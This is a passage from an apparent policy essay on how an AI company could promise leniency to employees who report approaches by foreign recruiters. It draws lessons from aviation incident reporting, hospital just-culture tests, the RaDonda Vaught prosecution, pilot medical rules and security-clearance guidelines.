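Many pilots misunderstood the proposal. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that nobody would give details of an incident if the FAA could then use them to build a case. Bond wasn't proposing to allow that, but Burton had asked him whether he could assume that suspicious pilots would notice the difference. An AI company should ask whether its own staff would notice before it cuts back one promise and keeps another.

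Bond and the advisory committee reached a compromise, which took effect on 1 July 1979:

- The waiver survived, but only for the person who filed the report, who now had to prove it.
- The deadline went from five days to ten.
- The FAA could finish its investigation and record a finding of violation.
- A pilot lost the waiver if the FAA had found any violation by him since the programme began in 1975. The FAA later shortened this to five years, the limit in the FAA's 1985 circular.
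- The FAA wrote the use bar into its regulations.

The number of reports doesn't seem to have fallen right away. According to the FAA's 1979 circular, NASA had received over 17,000 by that June, or about 450 a month. NASA's chart of monthly intake, which appears to show a running average, starts at about 445 in 1981. But the same number of reports may have covered fewer incidents, because once a report protected only its author, two pilots who had made the same mistake each had a reason to file. Eisenbraun predicted this at the time.

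Reports did fall later in 1981, to about 316 a month. The controllers' strike that August is a more likely cause than the new terms, because the government dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and controllers had written 44.5 per cent of the early reports. From mid-1979 to early 1985 the average was about 370 reports a month. The long-run growth since then has all come under the narrower promise, although forwarded airline reports account for much of it.

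Reynard thinks the tightening probably saved ASRS, because the FAA would otherwise have eventually ended both the broad waiver and the programme. He also thinks a reporting scheme could conceivably succeed without a waiver, but not without a use bar.

That may be right for a scheme run by NASA, but an earlier FAA scheme suggests a different answer when the body that receives reports can also punish the people who make them. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near misses itself. It withdrew immunity after about a year, and Eisenbraun writes that it then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. This evidence may be biased, because his source is testimony from opponents of Bond's plan. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a feasibility study for the US nuclear regulator, also describe an FAA near-miss programme of the late 1960s, and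 say that pilots had never had much confidence in its immunity. Still, a pilot whose name NASA keeps from the FAA needs less leniency. An engineer who reports to her own employer has no such protection, so the waiver probably matters more to her.

An AI company must also decide whether one person's report should protect others. The original aviation rule let a pilot describe a colleague's mistake without getting him into trouble. The same protection would help an engineer who is worried about a friend's new girlfriend. But an employee who was deliberately passing files could ask an accomplice to file a vague report that would protect them both. A company could instead protect only the person who reports, but let the friend make his own report when security first speaks to him and count that report as on time.

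### What the law promises hospital staff

Congress gave hospital staff a different mix of protections in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets a hospital send reports of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that looks for patterns in them. Lawyers who sue the hospital generally can't obtain these reports or use them in court, and state licensing boards can't use them to discipline a nurse. The Act doesn't protect the patient's chart or other records that exist separately from the reporting system.

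The Act also forbids a hospital from taking action against an employee for reporting in good faith. If it does, she can sue for reinstatement and back pay. But this protection doesn't cover the mistake itself. Suppose a nurse gives ten times the prescribed dose and reports it, and the infusion pump has also logged it. The hospital can't dismiss her for filing the report, but it can discipline her based on the log.

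Her own words could even count against her at work. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules under the Act in 2008, it took the view that hospitals may use protected reports internally, including in disciplinary decisions, as long as they don't punish anyone for reporting. So the Act bars outsiders from using her report against her but doesn't bar her employer, and it contains no waiver of sanction.

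An AI company can bind its own managers, but it can't stop a court from ordering it to hand over its files. Only legislators can do that, as Congress did for hospitals and Denmark's parliament did for aviation reports in 2001.

### Who holds each sanction

Only someone who can impose a penalty can promise not to impose it. Finlayson and Ims met a version of this problem when considering whether to copy ASRS for nuclear power. The nuclear regulator usually penalised the company that ran a plant and rarely the individual operator, so a waiver from the regulator would have protected the company, but an operator who confessed could still have lost his job.

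After a foreign approach, several different bodies can harm an employee:

| Who holds the sanction | What it can do | What the employer can truthfully promise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Dismiss her, cut her pay, restrict her access or sue her for leaking secrets | Not to dismiss, demote or sue her over an honest mistake that she reports |
| Prosecutors | Charge her, for example with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent | To pay for a lawyer who represents only her |
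| Export-control authorities | Fine her or bar her from dealing in controlled technology | To tell them that she came forward, if the company discloses the matter |
| Immigration authorities | Refuse, revoke or decline to extend her visa | Not to withdraw its sponsorship because she reported |
| Clearance agencies | Suspend or revoke a security clearance | To confirm when she reported and that she cooperated |
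| The foreign state | Threaten her relatives or publish embarrassing material | To help her contact people who may be able to protect them |

**Prosecutors.** Neither an employer nor an FBI agent can promise an employee that he won't be prosecuted. A defence lawyer can ask prosecutors for a proffer agreement, under which a suspect tells them what he knows and they agree not to use his words directly against him. They usually keep the right to follow leads from what he says and use the evidence they find. An employee who has passed files for months therefore needs a lawyer to ask for something stronger, such as a written agreement not to prosecute. Even that may bind only the office that signs it, which leaves other federal districts and state prosecutors free to bring charges.

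**Export-control authorities.** Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. The company may be liable as well as the engineer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces most of these rules, can reduce a company's penalty if the company voluntarily discloses a violation. The company may therefore benefit from disclosing what an engineer reports in confidence, and it should tell her this before she reports anything.

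Immigration authorities decide who gets a visa, so an employer can't promise one. But for many foreign engineers the most immediate danger is being dismissed, since someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An employer can remove much of the immigration risk by promising not to dismiss an engineer, and no one else has to sign that promise.

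The promises an employer can make alone therefore help most in the milder cases. They cover nearly everything that might worry the engineer who received an unsolicited message or the researcher whose consultancy is drifting. They give some help to the engineer who made the small disclosure, though she should talk to a lawyer about export rules. The engineer whose brother was visited by officials no longer has to fear losing her job, but her brother is still in danger. The promises offer very little to the employee who wants to stop passing files.

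### Sample wording

The draft below is for a company that has no agreement with the government. Half of its sentences overpromise.

| Draft sentence | Verdict | Reason or safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not punish you for reporting a contact in good faith, even if it turns out to be innocent." | Can keep | The company controls this completely. |
| "We will not use your report, or anything we find because of it, to discipline you for an honest mistake." | Can keep | Investigators must record what they knew before the report arrived. |
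| "If we already knew about the contact, we still won't dismiss you or cut your pay for an honest mistake that you report within 10 days of realising what was happening." | Can keep | This is the waiver. The company has to define "honest mistake" elsewhere in the policy. |
| "We will pay for a lawyer who represents only you, and you can talk to the lawyer before you tell us anything." | Can keep | The company needs to choose a budget and let her choose the lawyer. |
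| "We will keep your report confidential." | **Overpromises** | "We will show your report only to the people listed here, unless the law requires us to go further. We will warn you first if we legally can." |
| "You will not face prosecution." | **Overpromises** | "We cannot speak for prosecutors." |
| "Your visa is safe." | **Overpromises** | "We will not withdraw your visa sponsorship because you reported." |
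| "Reporting will not affect your work." | **Overpromises** | "We may restrict your access while we look into the contact. We will not treat this as a punishment." |

Of the promises in the policy, a company is most likely to overlook the problem with confidentiality. Managers may sincerely intend to keep a report secret, but a court can order them to produce the file. A safer promise states this limit. It is less comforting, but an engineer who reads it knows what to ask her lawyer.

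Someone with authority over dismissals has to sign the policy. A head of security can't bind the human resources department, and neither can stop the legal department from suing, so the chief executive should probably sign for all three. The company should also put the main promises into employment contracts, since it can usually rewrite a staff handbook at any time. When Bond tried to withdraw the FAA's waiver with a speech, the advisory committee and Congress pushed back. Most AI engineers have no such committee, so the contract should state that any change to the promises applies only to reports made after the change.

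If the company wants to promise anything about prosecution, it needs a written commitment from the Justice Department. An FBI agent may sincerely tell a staff meeting that people who come forward have nothing to worry about, but the prosecutor who later reads the file has not agreed to that.

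## Drawing the line between protected and excluded conduct

Several of the sample promises depend on the words "honest mistake", so a company that makes these promises has to define the term. Engineers who can't tell whether they are protected will probably assume they aren't and keep quiet. Aviation regulators mostly draw the line by listing the conduct they won't protect, while hospital managers try to work out what the person was thinking.

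### What aviation excludes

The FAA's waiver of sanction doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent or qualified to fly. These exclusions have barely changed since 1996, when the version of the programme described in *Advisory Circular 00-46D* took effect.

Some exclusions remove more protection than others. Suppose a pilot deliberately descends below the permitted altitude to show a passenger her house, and then reports it to NASA. He can't claim the waiver, but NASA still removes his name and the FAA still can't use his report as evidence. The same is true of a pilot whose report shows that he doesn't understand his instruments. But if a report describes a crime or an accident, the reporter loses every protection. NASA leaves the reporter's name on these reports. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA,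 and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

NASA tells people not to report crimes, such as hijackings, bomb threats and drug running, to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who reports a bomb threat to ASRS can lose confidentiality even if someone else made the threat.

An AI company shouldn't copy that rule. Recruiting someone to steal trade secrets for a foreign government is a crime, so a good report of a foreign approach will often describe a possible crime. Under a rule like NASA's, Google might have had to give the Justice Department the name of the engineer who reported the woman at the gym. A company should exclude only crimes the reporter committed.

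The airlines' own programmes have a longer list of exclusions. Under the FAA's 2020 circular on ASAP, the review committee rejects any report that appears to involve one of the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. It also rejects reports of reckless conduct, which means gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it, and of intentional conduct, which means doing something the person knows is prohibited. Reports of events outside the scope of the person's job are excluded too. The committee may also exclude someone who repeats a mistake it has already dealt with.

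If the committee rejects a report because of the Big Five, the FAA can use everything the employee wrote or told the committee as evidence against him. It can also pass the report to the police, and the airline can use it to discipline him. If the committee rejects a report for another reason, such as recklessness, the FAA may use only the basic facts, including the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. It then has to find its own evidence. For example, the FAA can't use a mechanic's admission that he knowingly skipped an inspection as evidence against him unless he also admits that he faked the paperwork.

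Since 2018, a law reprinted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* has required committees to presume at first that a report qualifies. If a committee later rejects the report, the reporter loses the promise of leniency and the report loses its legal protection from disclosure. Employees therefore learn whether the programme covers them only after they have confessed. That may not worry a pilot who drifted off course, because committees see such reports all the time. An engineer who has been talking to a spy has no such precedents, which is another reason for her to describe the facts to her own lawyer first.

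Two of the ASAP exclusions would fit AI staff badly. One excludes off-duty events, but recruiters like to meet people in gyms, on dating apps and at conference bars, so it would rule out many of the approaches a company most wants to hear about. The other excludes reports that "appear to involve possible criminal activity", which is a low threshold. An engineer who told someone she thought was a friend the size of an unreleased model might appear to have leaked a trade secret to a foreign government, even though the US law on economic espionage requires that she intended or knew that her act would benefit a foreign state.

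### How hospitals sort conduct

Many hospitals use categories devised by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked on aviation safety before turning to healthcare. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he illustrates them mainly with examples from driving and nursing. Sophia, an online course provider, sums up his three responses as console, coach and sanction.

| Category | What the person did | Example | Response |
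|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Something they didn't mean to do | A driver drifts over the speed limit without noticing | Console them, and fix whatever made the slip likely |
| At-risk behaviour | Took a risk that they didn't see or thought was justified | A nurse skips the second identity check because she knows the patient | Coach them, and remove the rewards for taking the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk | A driver gets behind the wheel drunk | Punish them |

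Marx says nurse managers regard at-risk behaviour as the biggest source of harm. He wants managers to judge the choice someone made regardless of the harm it did, so a surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check should face the same response whether or not he operates on the wrong leg. He also accepts that breaking a rule is sometimes right. A hospital may declare a particular shortcut reckless, but it has to enforce that, or "the employees will call their bluff".

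A simpler check is the substitution test, which the aviation researcher Neil Johnston devised in 1995 and the psychologist James Reason popularised. Managers ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing or replacing the person won't prevent the next accident. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) recommends a similar question for telling at-risk behaviour from recklessness.

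England's National Health Service (NHS) built Reason's ideas into a decision tree for managers, which it later replaced with NHS England's *A just culture guide*. That guide has now been superseded in turn: the current test is NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which came out in May 2025. According to the Social Partnership Forum, which brings together NHS employers and unions, it replaces the guide. Managers may use it only after an investigation of the wider system has begun to raise concerns about one person, and someone from patient safety has to apply it together with someone from the workforce team. They go through five steps:

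1. **Substitution.** Would colleagues with similar experience have acted in the same way? If so, the managers go back to looking at the system. They also do this if the person missed the training that colleagues received or lacked proper supervision.
2. **Foresight.** Did a protocol cover the action, and was it workable? If not, the managers again look at the system.
3. **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or an intention to cause harm? If so, they leave the test and follow the organisation's own rules, which may mean calling a professional regulator or the police.
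4. **Health.** Did illness, drink or drugs play a part? If so, they follow the policy on health at work.
5. **Mitigating circumstances.** If there were significant ones, action against the person may not be appropriate. If there were none, the managers can choose supervision, retraining or discipline.

The order of the steps matters for foreign approaches because a manager who suspects recklessness stops at the third step, before considering mitigating circumstances such as threats to an employee's family. This rarely causes trouble in hospitals, where few nurses give the wrong drug because of such threats.

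The NHS has also applied just culture to incidents that involve an adversary. *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security*, which NHS England last edited in May 2026, includes a case study of a doctor who starts seeing patients before she has finished her induction. Months later, a fake IT supplier emails her and she gives it her password. She then sees a warning about the email but doesn't report what she did, because everything still seems to be working. The attackers compromise the system. Her employer concludes that she should have spoken up, but also that it should have supported her better and given her time for security training.

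Dr H, who gave away her password because attackers tricked her, resembles an engineer fooled by a recruiter. In both cases someone deliberately caused the mistake, and the employer can still ask why the trick worked and why the victim kept quiet. The organisation also hesitated to report. It had already had three such incidents that year and feared regulatory action, so it first went to a regional body instead of the national teams. The case study doesn't help, however, with someone who gives away a password because attackers threatened them.

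### Judging intent after the fact

The main criticism of these tests is that managers have to judge what someone was thinking when they already know the outcome. Marx calls one form of this problem severity bias. He says hospitals have tended to look for someone to blame when a patient is harmed and to overlook the conduct when nobody is. Suppose two engineers each tell a stranger how large an unreleased model is, and only one of the figures turns up in a foreign competitor's presentation. Their choices were equally bad, but the manager of the engineer whose figure turned up will find it much easier to believe that she must have known better.

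Managers also judge people unevenly. When Marx's firm asked hospital staff about a doctor and a nurse who had both failed to wash their hands, the staff had "radically different views" about what accountability should look like. Ethnic minority staff were over-represented in disciplinary cases at Mersey Care, an NHS trust in Liverpool, as at many other trusts, according to *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview published by the health managers' union MiP. NHS England hoped its earlier guide would reduce unconscious bias by making every manager ask the same questions.

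This could be an even bigger problem at an AI company. If an engineer grew up in the country that the recruiter works for, a manager may assume that she recognised the approach, but see a colleague from Ohio who did the same thing as merely naive. The company could ask reviewers to classify the conduct before they learn the engineer's name or nationality, or whether the information caused any damage. If she says somebody threatened her relatives, the reviewers may need to know about them, but they can find that out later.

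Sidney Dekker, an Australian psychologist, wants organisations to spend less effort on sorting people into categories. His alternative, restorative just culture, first asks who is hurt, what they need, and whose responsibility it is to meet that need. Oates describes it as asking "what was responsible, not who was responsible". NHS England now tells managers to consider Dekker's three questions before they use its tool.

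Mersey Care adopted it in 2016. Disciplinary investigations fell by 54 per cent in two years, although the workforce more than doubled, according to the trust's account published by NHS England (2019). The trust estimated that it had saved 1.7 million pounds on suspensions and cover for suspended staff. By October 2020, investigations had fallen by 85 per cent and suspensions by 95 per cent, while the workforce had grown by 135 per cent, according to Northumbria University (2020). If the investigation and workforce figures use the same baseline, investigations per employee fell by about 94 per cent.

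The figures come from the trust and a university that runs courses with it, so both have a reason to present the approach favourably. Managers can also cut the number of investigations just by opening fewer, which needn't make patients safer. The trust's staff survey results did improve each year, particularly on safety. The NHS Leadership Academy's *Theory and Practice* lists staff feeling more open and able to speak up among the effects found in a study of Mersey Care, but Dekker and people from the trust helped write it. This is decent evidence that an employer can discipline far fewer people without obvious disaster, but weaker evidence on whether people report more of their mistakes.

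Dekker's questions would suit a deceived engineer, since she may well be the one hurt and her brother may need help too. But a security team can't adopt his whole philosophy. In the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Transcript* of a talk in New Zealand, a speaker from Mersey Care gives Dekker's definition of just culture, under which nobody's account is right or wrong. Investigators of a foreign approach have to decide whether an account is true, because a recruited employee might file a false one to find out what the investigators know.

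### The nurse who admitted a fatal mistake

A prosecutor can ignore an employer's test, however fair it is. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was looking after Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who needed a sedative before a scan. Vaught instead took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, from a computerised cabinet without double-checking what it was. She missed several warning signs, including that vecuronium is a powder and the sedative is a liquid. She injected Murphey and left her to be scanned, and by the time anyone discovered the mistake Murphey was brain-dead.

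Vaught admitted the error as soon as she realised it, and the state board initially took no action against her (Daily Herald, 2022). The hospital dismissed her eight days after she reported the error. In 2019 police arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

Much of the trial was about the difference between error and recklessness. A prosecutor compared Vaught to a drunk driver, Marx's standard example of recklessness, and said she was worse because it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed. Her lawyer replied that she couldn't have recklessly ignored the warning signs if she believed she had the right drug. In March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of gross neglect and the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent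 Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022).

Marx would punish only people who consciously ignore a risk. Criminal negligence can also cover people who fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. So even if a hospital and a prosecutor agree about what a nurse was thinking, the hospital may want to coach her and the prosecutor may want to imprison her.

The jury heard a recording of an interview in which Vaught told law enforcement officials that she had "probably just killed a patient". A promise from her employer about incident reports would not have covered that statement. Similarly, an engineer could be well protected when she tells her company's security team about a foreign approach, but not when she repeats the account to the FBI.

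The judge sentenced Vaught to three years' probation, and she permanently lost her nursing licence (Schell, 2024, *As the First State to Decriminalize Medical Errors, Kentucky Reinforces the Importance*). She completed her probation in May 2025, according to EBSCO.

Many nurses expected the case to make their colleagues hide mistakes. The American Nurses Association said the verdict set a dangerous precedent of "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes", and nurses told Fortune (2022) that they thought others would report much less. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with eight nurses at a teaching hospital in the summer after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly people reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor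 mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses hadn't admitted them.

These are predictions from worried people, and eight nurses from one hospital can't show how many reports were never filed. Dekeseredy and colleagues note that few studies have tried to quantify the effect. The national survey results in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) all predate the prosecution, so they can't measure its effect. The case probably discouraged some nurses from reporting, but the size of the effect is unknown.

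Kentucky changed its law in response to such fears. Since 15 July 2024, health workers there have been immune from criminal liability for harm caused by an act or omission in providing care. The Kentucky Legislature's *Definitions for section -- Immunity from criminal liability -- Exceptions* (2024) excludes gross negligence and "wanton, willful, malicious, or intentional misconduct" from this immunity. Kentucky was the first state to pass such a law, according to ECRI's *Kentucky law prevents practitioners from being criminally charged for medical errors*.

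It isn't clear that the statute would have protected Vaught. Schell, a lawyer who defends health workers, writes that it is not yet known what Kentucky's courts will treat as gross negligence. She presumes they would require an intent to harm the patient. A prosecutor could argue for a much broader meaning, and Vaught's jury found her guilty of gross neglect.

The statute protects a nurse whether she reports her mistake or hides it, so it removes one reason to keep quiet but doesn't encourage her to report. If legislators write a similar law for people approached by foreign states, they could grant immunity only to those who report promptly.

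### The five cases under both sets of rules

The aviation and hospital rules work well for the first three of the five cases set out at the beginning, but not for the last two.

| Case | Aviation rules | Hospital tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The unsolicited message | She has broken no rule | Anyone could have received it | Protect her |
| 2. The drifting consultancy | Intentional if she knew her employer banned the work, and off duty in any case | Human error at first, at-risk behaviour later | Protect and coach her, but drop the off-duty exclusion |
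| 3. Pressure through relatives | She has broken no rule | She has done nothing wrong | Protect her, and find help for her brother |
| 4. The small disclosure | Intentional if she knew the figure was confidential | Probably at-risk behaviour | The rules conflict, and neither deals with threats |
| 5. Continuing cooperation | Possible crime | Deliberate harm | Both exclude him, so he has little reason to report |

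The NHS foresight test is the most useful one for the consultancy case. If the company's policy tells staff to avoid "inappropriate outside work" and nobody has ever explained what that means, the researcher had no workable rule to follow, so the company should rewrite the policy before it blames her. If the policy clearly told her to get approval and she didn't bother because her colleagues never do, her manager should coach her, and probably them as well. She loses the tests' protection once she works out who the client is and sends another report anyway.

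The small disclosure is harder to classify because the FAA and Marx define deliberate conduct differently. The FAA asks whether the person knew the act was prohibited. An engineer who tells a friend a confidential figure knows she shouldn't, so an ASAP committee would probably have to reject her report. Marx asks whether she knew she was taking a serious risk, and she thought she was chatting to someone harmless. Patient Safety Solutions reports that organisations often treat knowing policy violations as reckless when most are at-risk behaviour.

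Marx's answer makes more sense here because a skilled recruiter works hard to make the risk look small. It also gives the company something to fix. If half of her team mention such figures at parties, she passes the substitution test and the company has a wider problem.

Now suppose the friend threatens to tell her employer about the figure unless she sends the document, and she sends it. This time she knows who is asking and that sending the document is forbidden. An ASAP committee would reject her report because she acted intentionally. Managers using the NHS tool would probably find recklessness at the third step and end the test before asking about the threat.

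Each field has something close to an exception for the engineer. In an emergency that requires immediate action, a pilot may break flight rules as far as necessary, and an ASAP committee can accept his report if events outside his control forced him to break them. But the committee has to consider whether breaking the rule may have been the safest course. A pilot whose engine is on fire could meet that test. The engineer's choice wasn't the safest course, because she could have called the security team, although many people would have been too frightened to call.

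Marx's 2019 list of behaviours has five categories, up from three, according to Patient Safety Solutions' summary. One addition is knowingly causing harm, which he says is sometimes justified. That justification could protect an engineer who sends a file because armed men are threatening her brother. It doesn't protect someone who gave in to a threat she should have resisted, even if punishing her would be harsh. Neither aviation nor healthcare has a settled category for such cases, probably because pilots and nurses rarely need one.

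Criminal law excuses some coerced conduct through the defence of duress, but the defence is narrow. American courts generally accept it only if someone threatened death or serious injury and the defendant had no reasonable chance to escape or get help. An engineer whose friend threatened to expose her would not meet the first condition, and probably not the second if she had a few days to think.

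Both fields would clearly deny protection to the employee who has been passing files for months, but that doesn't help here. An ASAP committee would send his report to investigators, who could use all of it, and a hospital would call the police. Either response may be fair, particularly if he did it for money. But he has the least reason to report, even though his report could be more useful than the other four combined because it would stop an ongoing leak.

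### Ways to fill the gap

A company could add a duress category to its definition of an honest mistake. The wording might be: "If someone threatened you or a person close to you, we will take that into account before we decide whether you did anything wrong." This is fair to the engineer, but threats are difficult to check. An official may have threatened her brother in person, in another country. Recruiters could also exploit the category by telling their sources to claim, if caught, that they were threatened.

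It is also hard to decide which threats should count. If the company recognises only threats of violence, as the courts generally do, it will miss blackmail and pressure on a relative's business. If it recognises any kind of pressure, an employee who sold documents can say he was afraid of embarrassment. The substitution test could help. Reviewers would ask whether a colleague with the same relatives, facing the same threat, would probably have given in. They would still be guessing, but at least about the employee's situation rather than character.

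A second option is to set a cut-off at the first report. The company forgives whatever the employee did before she first came forward, but nothing she does afterwards. A date is much easier to establish than a state of mind, especially if an outside body receives and date-stamps the report. The cut-off also weakens blackmail, because a foreign contact can threaten an employee with exposure only while she fears what her employer will do, and she can end that fear at any time by reporting.

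To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose the company excludes all deliberate conduct, and reporting does the engineer 40 units of harm after she has revealed the figure and 80 after she has sent the document. Each thing she does for the recruiter makes it harder for her to get out, which is what he wants. With a cut-off, reporting might do her only 5 units of harm at either point, because she would lose only some access for a while.

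But if reporting costs 5 today and 5 next month, she has no reason to hurry. A thief could also sell files for a year and report himself on the morning that the auditors arrive. A simple cut-off is therefore too generous, and a company would do better to combine the two approaches according to when the employee realised what was happening:

- **Before she realised.** The company treats anything she gave away as an honest mistake, as long as she reports it within 10 days of realising.
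- **Afterwards, under threat.** Reviewers consider the threat first, and only then whether she was reckless. In effect they move the last step of the NHS tool ahead of the third.
- **Afterwards, for money or another reward.** The company makes no promise to keep her on, but her report counts in her favour.

Under these rules, the engineer is safe from dismissal if she reports when her friend asks for the document. If she sends it under threat and reports two days later, she will probably keep her job, though she can't be certain. If she sends it because he offers her 5,000 dollars, she will probably lose her job.

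Reviewers would have to judge each act separately, because motives change. Someone may start selling reports and later want to stop, but the buyer may threaten him to make him continue. The company can excuse what he did under threat without excusing the earlier sales. It would still have to decide when he realised who the buyer was, and he has an incentive to give a late date. Messages may establish the date. If they don't, the company should probably accept his date unless it has evidence against it, just as ASAP committees presume that a report qualifies until they find a reason to reject it.

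None of this would bind a prosecutor, so the employee who has passed files for months should still call his own lawyer first. The company should tell him plainly that it will probably dismiss him, since his lawyer will tell him so anyway.

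## Handling a reporter who may now be a security risk

Suppose the engineer whose brother abroad was visited by officials reports the visit the same evening. She has broken no rule, so the company has no reason to discipline her. But the officials still know where her brother lives and could use him to pressure her. Because she can still copy parts of an unreleased model, she may lose access to her work anyway.

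A pilot who reports an altitude error after mishearing a clearance is probably not much more likely than his colleagues to mishear another, so he can keep flying while NASA reads his report. An engineer who reports a foreign approach, however, is also warning the company that someone may soon put her under pressure. The company can take away her access without breaking its promise not to punish her.

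Taking a reporter off a project for security reasons may feel to her much like a punishment. She loses the project she cares about, her colleagues wonder why, and her next promotion may depend on work she can no longer do.

### Pilots who have to report an illness

Aviation's closest parallel is in its medical rules. US pilots need a medical certificate to fly and must disclose mental health treatment to the FAA. A pilot with depression has done nothing wrong, but the FAA may ground him because of what could happen on a later flight. According to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health issues* (2026), an expert panel found that about 20 per cent of pilots and controllers who report a mental health problem initially lose permission to work. Approval to take an antidepressant can take more than a year.

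Many pilots avoid healthcare because they fear losing their flying status. William Hoffman of the University of North Dakota and his colleagues surveyed 3,765 US pilots between 2019 and 2021 and published the main results in 2022. Of these pilots, 56 per cent said they had avoided healthcare for this reason at some point. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* reports almost the same rate, 55 per cent, in a separate survey of 1,405 Canadian pilots.

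The 56 per cent figure covers behaviour that varies widely in seriousness. Practical Neurology reports that 26.8 per cent of the American pilots had misrepresented or withheld information on a health questionnaire, and 7 per cent had hidden a prescription medicine. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* reports that, of the 264 military pilots surveyed, 72 per cent had avoided care in some way, more than half had sought medical care informally, and about a third had flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should look at.

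Hoffman's team recruited through Air Force clinics and advertisements on social media channels that pilots use. Pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to respond, so 56 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for all American pilots. The Canadian survey also relied on volunteers, so its similar result doesn't remove this doubt. But even if the true figure were half as large, the FAA would be missing much of the information it most needs.

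*Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, of whom 28.3 per cent didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. Even under a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their careers, only 54 per cent said they would report. No regulator could honestly give that guarantee to a pilot who is too ill to fly, and an AI company can't honestly tell an engineer that a report will never affect her access.

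American reformers have mostly tried to make groundings rarer and shorter. In 2024 a committee convened by the FAA made 24 recommendations, including a non-punitive pathway for disclosing mental health conditions (AOPA, *FAA publishes mental health recommendations*). The committee also wanted to let pilots have therapy without disclosing it (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Pushed to Fix Mental Health Barriers for Pilots, Controllers*, 2024). In August 2026 the FAA began letting medical examiners renew certificates for eligible pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions (Ryan, *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*, 2026).

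The Senate unanimously passed a broader bill on 24 September 2026. It would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules, and two years to adopt the committee's recommendations or explain to Congress why it rejected any of them. It would also authorise up to $15 million a year to train more examiners and reduce the case backlog. The House passed its own version in 2025 but has to act again because the Senate amended the text, according to *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (Ryan, 2026).

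These changes are too recent to show whether pilots will disclose more, but they suggest steps an AI company could take without making false promises. It could exempt trivial contacts from any review of access, as the committee wanted for talk therapy. It could also tell staff how long a review takes and employ enough reviewers to finish on time.

### Getting pilots back to work after treatment

Pilots with alcohol problems have a set route back to flying. The Air Line Pilots Association created the Human Intervention Motivational Study (HIMS) in 1974 with a federal grant and the cooperation of the FAA and airlines. The programme arranges diagnosis and treatment, helps pilots return to work and monitors them afterwards. Before HIMS, the FAA had no rehabilitation programme to encourage pilots to seek help. More than 90 per cent of the pilots in HIMS had an alcohol use disorder, according to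 limited data cited by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

An engineer who reports pressure on her family would benefit from something similar, because she could see from the start how she might get her old job back. It is hard to say how well HIMS works. The online wiki article *Human Intervention Motivation Study* gives the programme's claimed success rate as 85 per cent. When Congress ordered an independent study, HIMS administrators repeatedly refused to let a single statistician analyse their outcome data, even with the names removed. They also rejected an offer to have HIMS staff run the analysis.

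The National Academies' *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023) also obtained few accounts from pilots. Its public call for their experiences drew nine responses, while the equivalent programme for flight attendants produced more than 1,000. The pilots invited to a workshop were advised not to take part after talking to union representatives and senior airline staff.

None of this proves that HIMS fails, but outsiders have no good reason to believe a figure they can't check. The National Academies' *Policy Brief for Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* adds that some of the available data didn't fit the claims of success. It also suggests that a sizable share of pilots who probably have a disorder aren't treated through HIMS. A success rate that covers only pilots who enter the programme leaves out those who are too frightened to enter it.

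The committee told the FAA to make airlines remove policy features that deter people from seeking help early. It also wanted HIMS to record how many pilots contact it, how many go on to treatment and how they fare in the long run. In August 2026, the FAA agreed to review a pilot group's petition for changes to HIMS monitoring and the path back to unrestricted certification (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review*). An AI company should keep similar records from the start, including how many reporters lost access and how many got it back.

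### How clearance officials treat a reported threat

The US government has rules for people who report foreign pressure while holding a sensitive job. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017, sets the criteria officials use to grant or withdraw security clearances. Its text appears in the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017). The directive doesn't cover AI staff who have neither a clearance nor a government-designated sensitive position, but a company could borrow from it.

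Under the guideline on foreign influence, a relative abroad can count against an employee if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or coercion. Signs that foreign representatives are trying to make her more vulnerable can also count against her. Officials can count it in her favour if she promptly followed her agency's rules on reporting foreign contacts, requests and threats. Under another guideline, they can credit "positive steps to reduce or eliminate vulnerability" to exploitation or duress.

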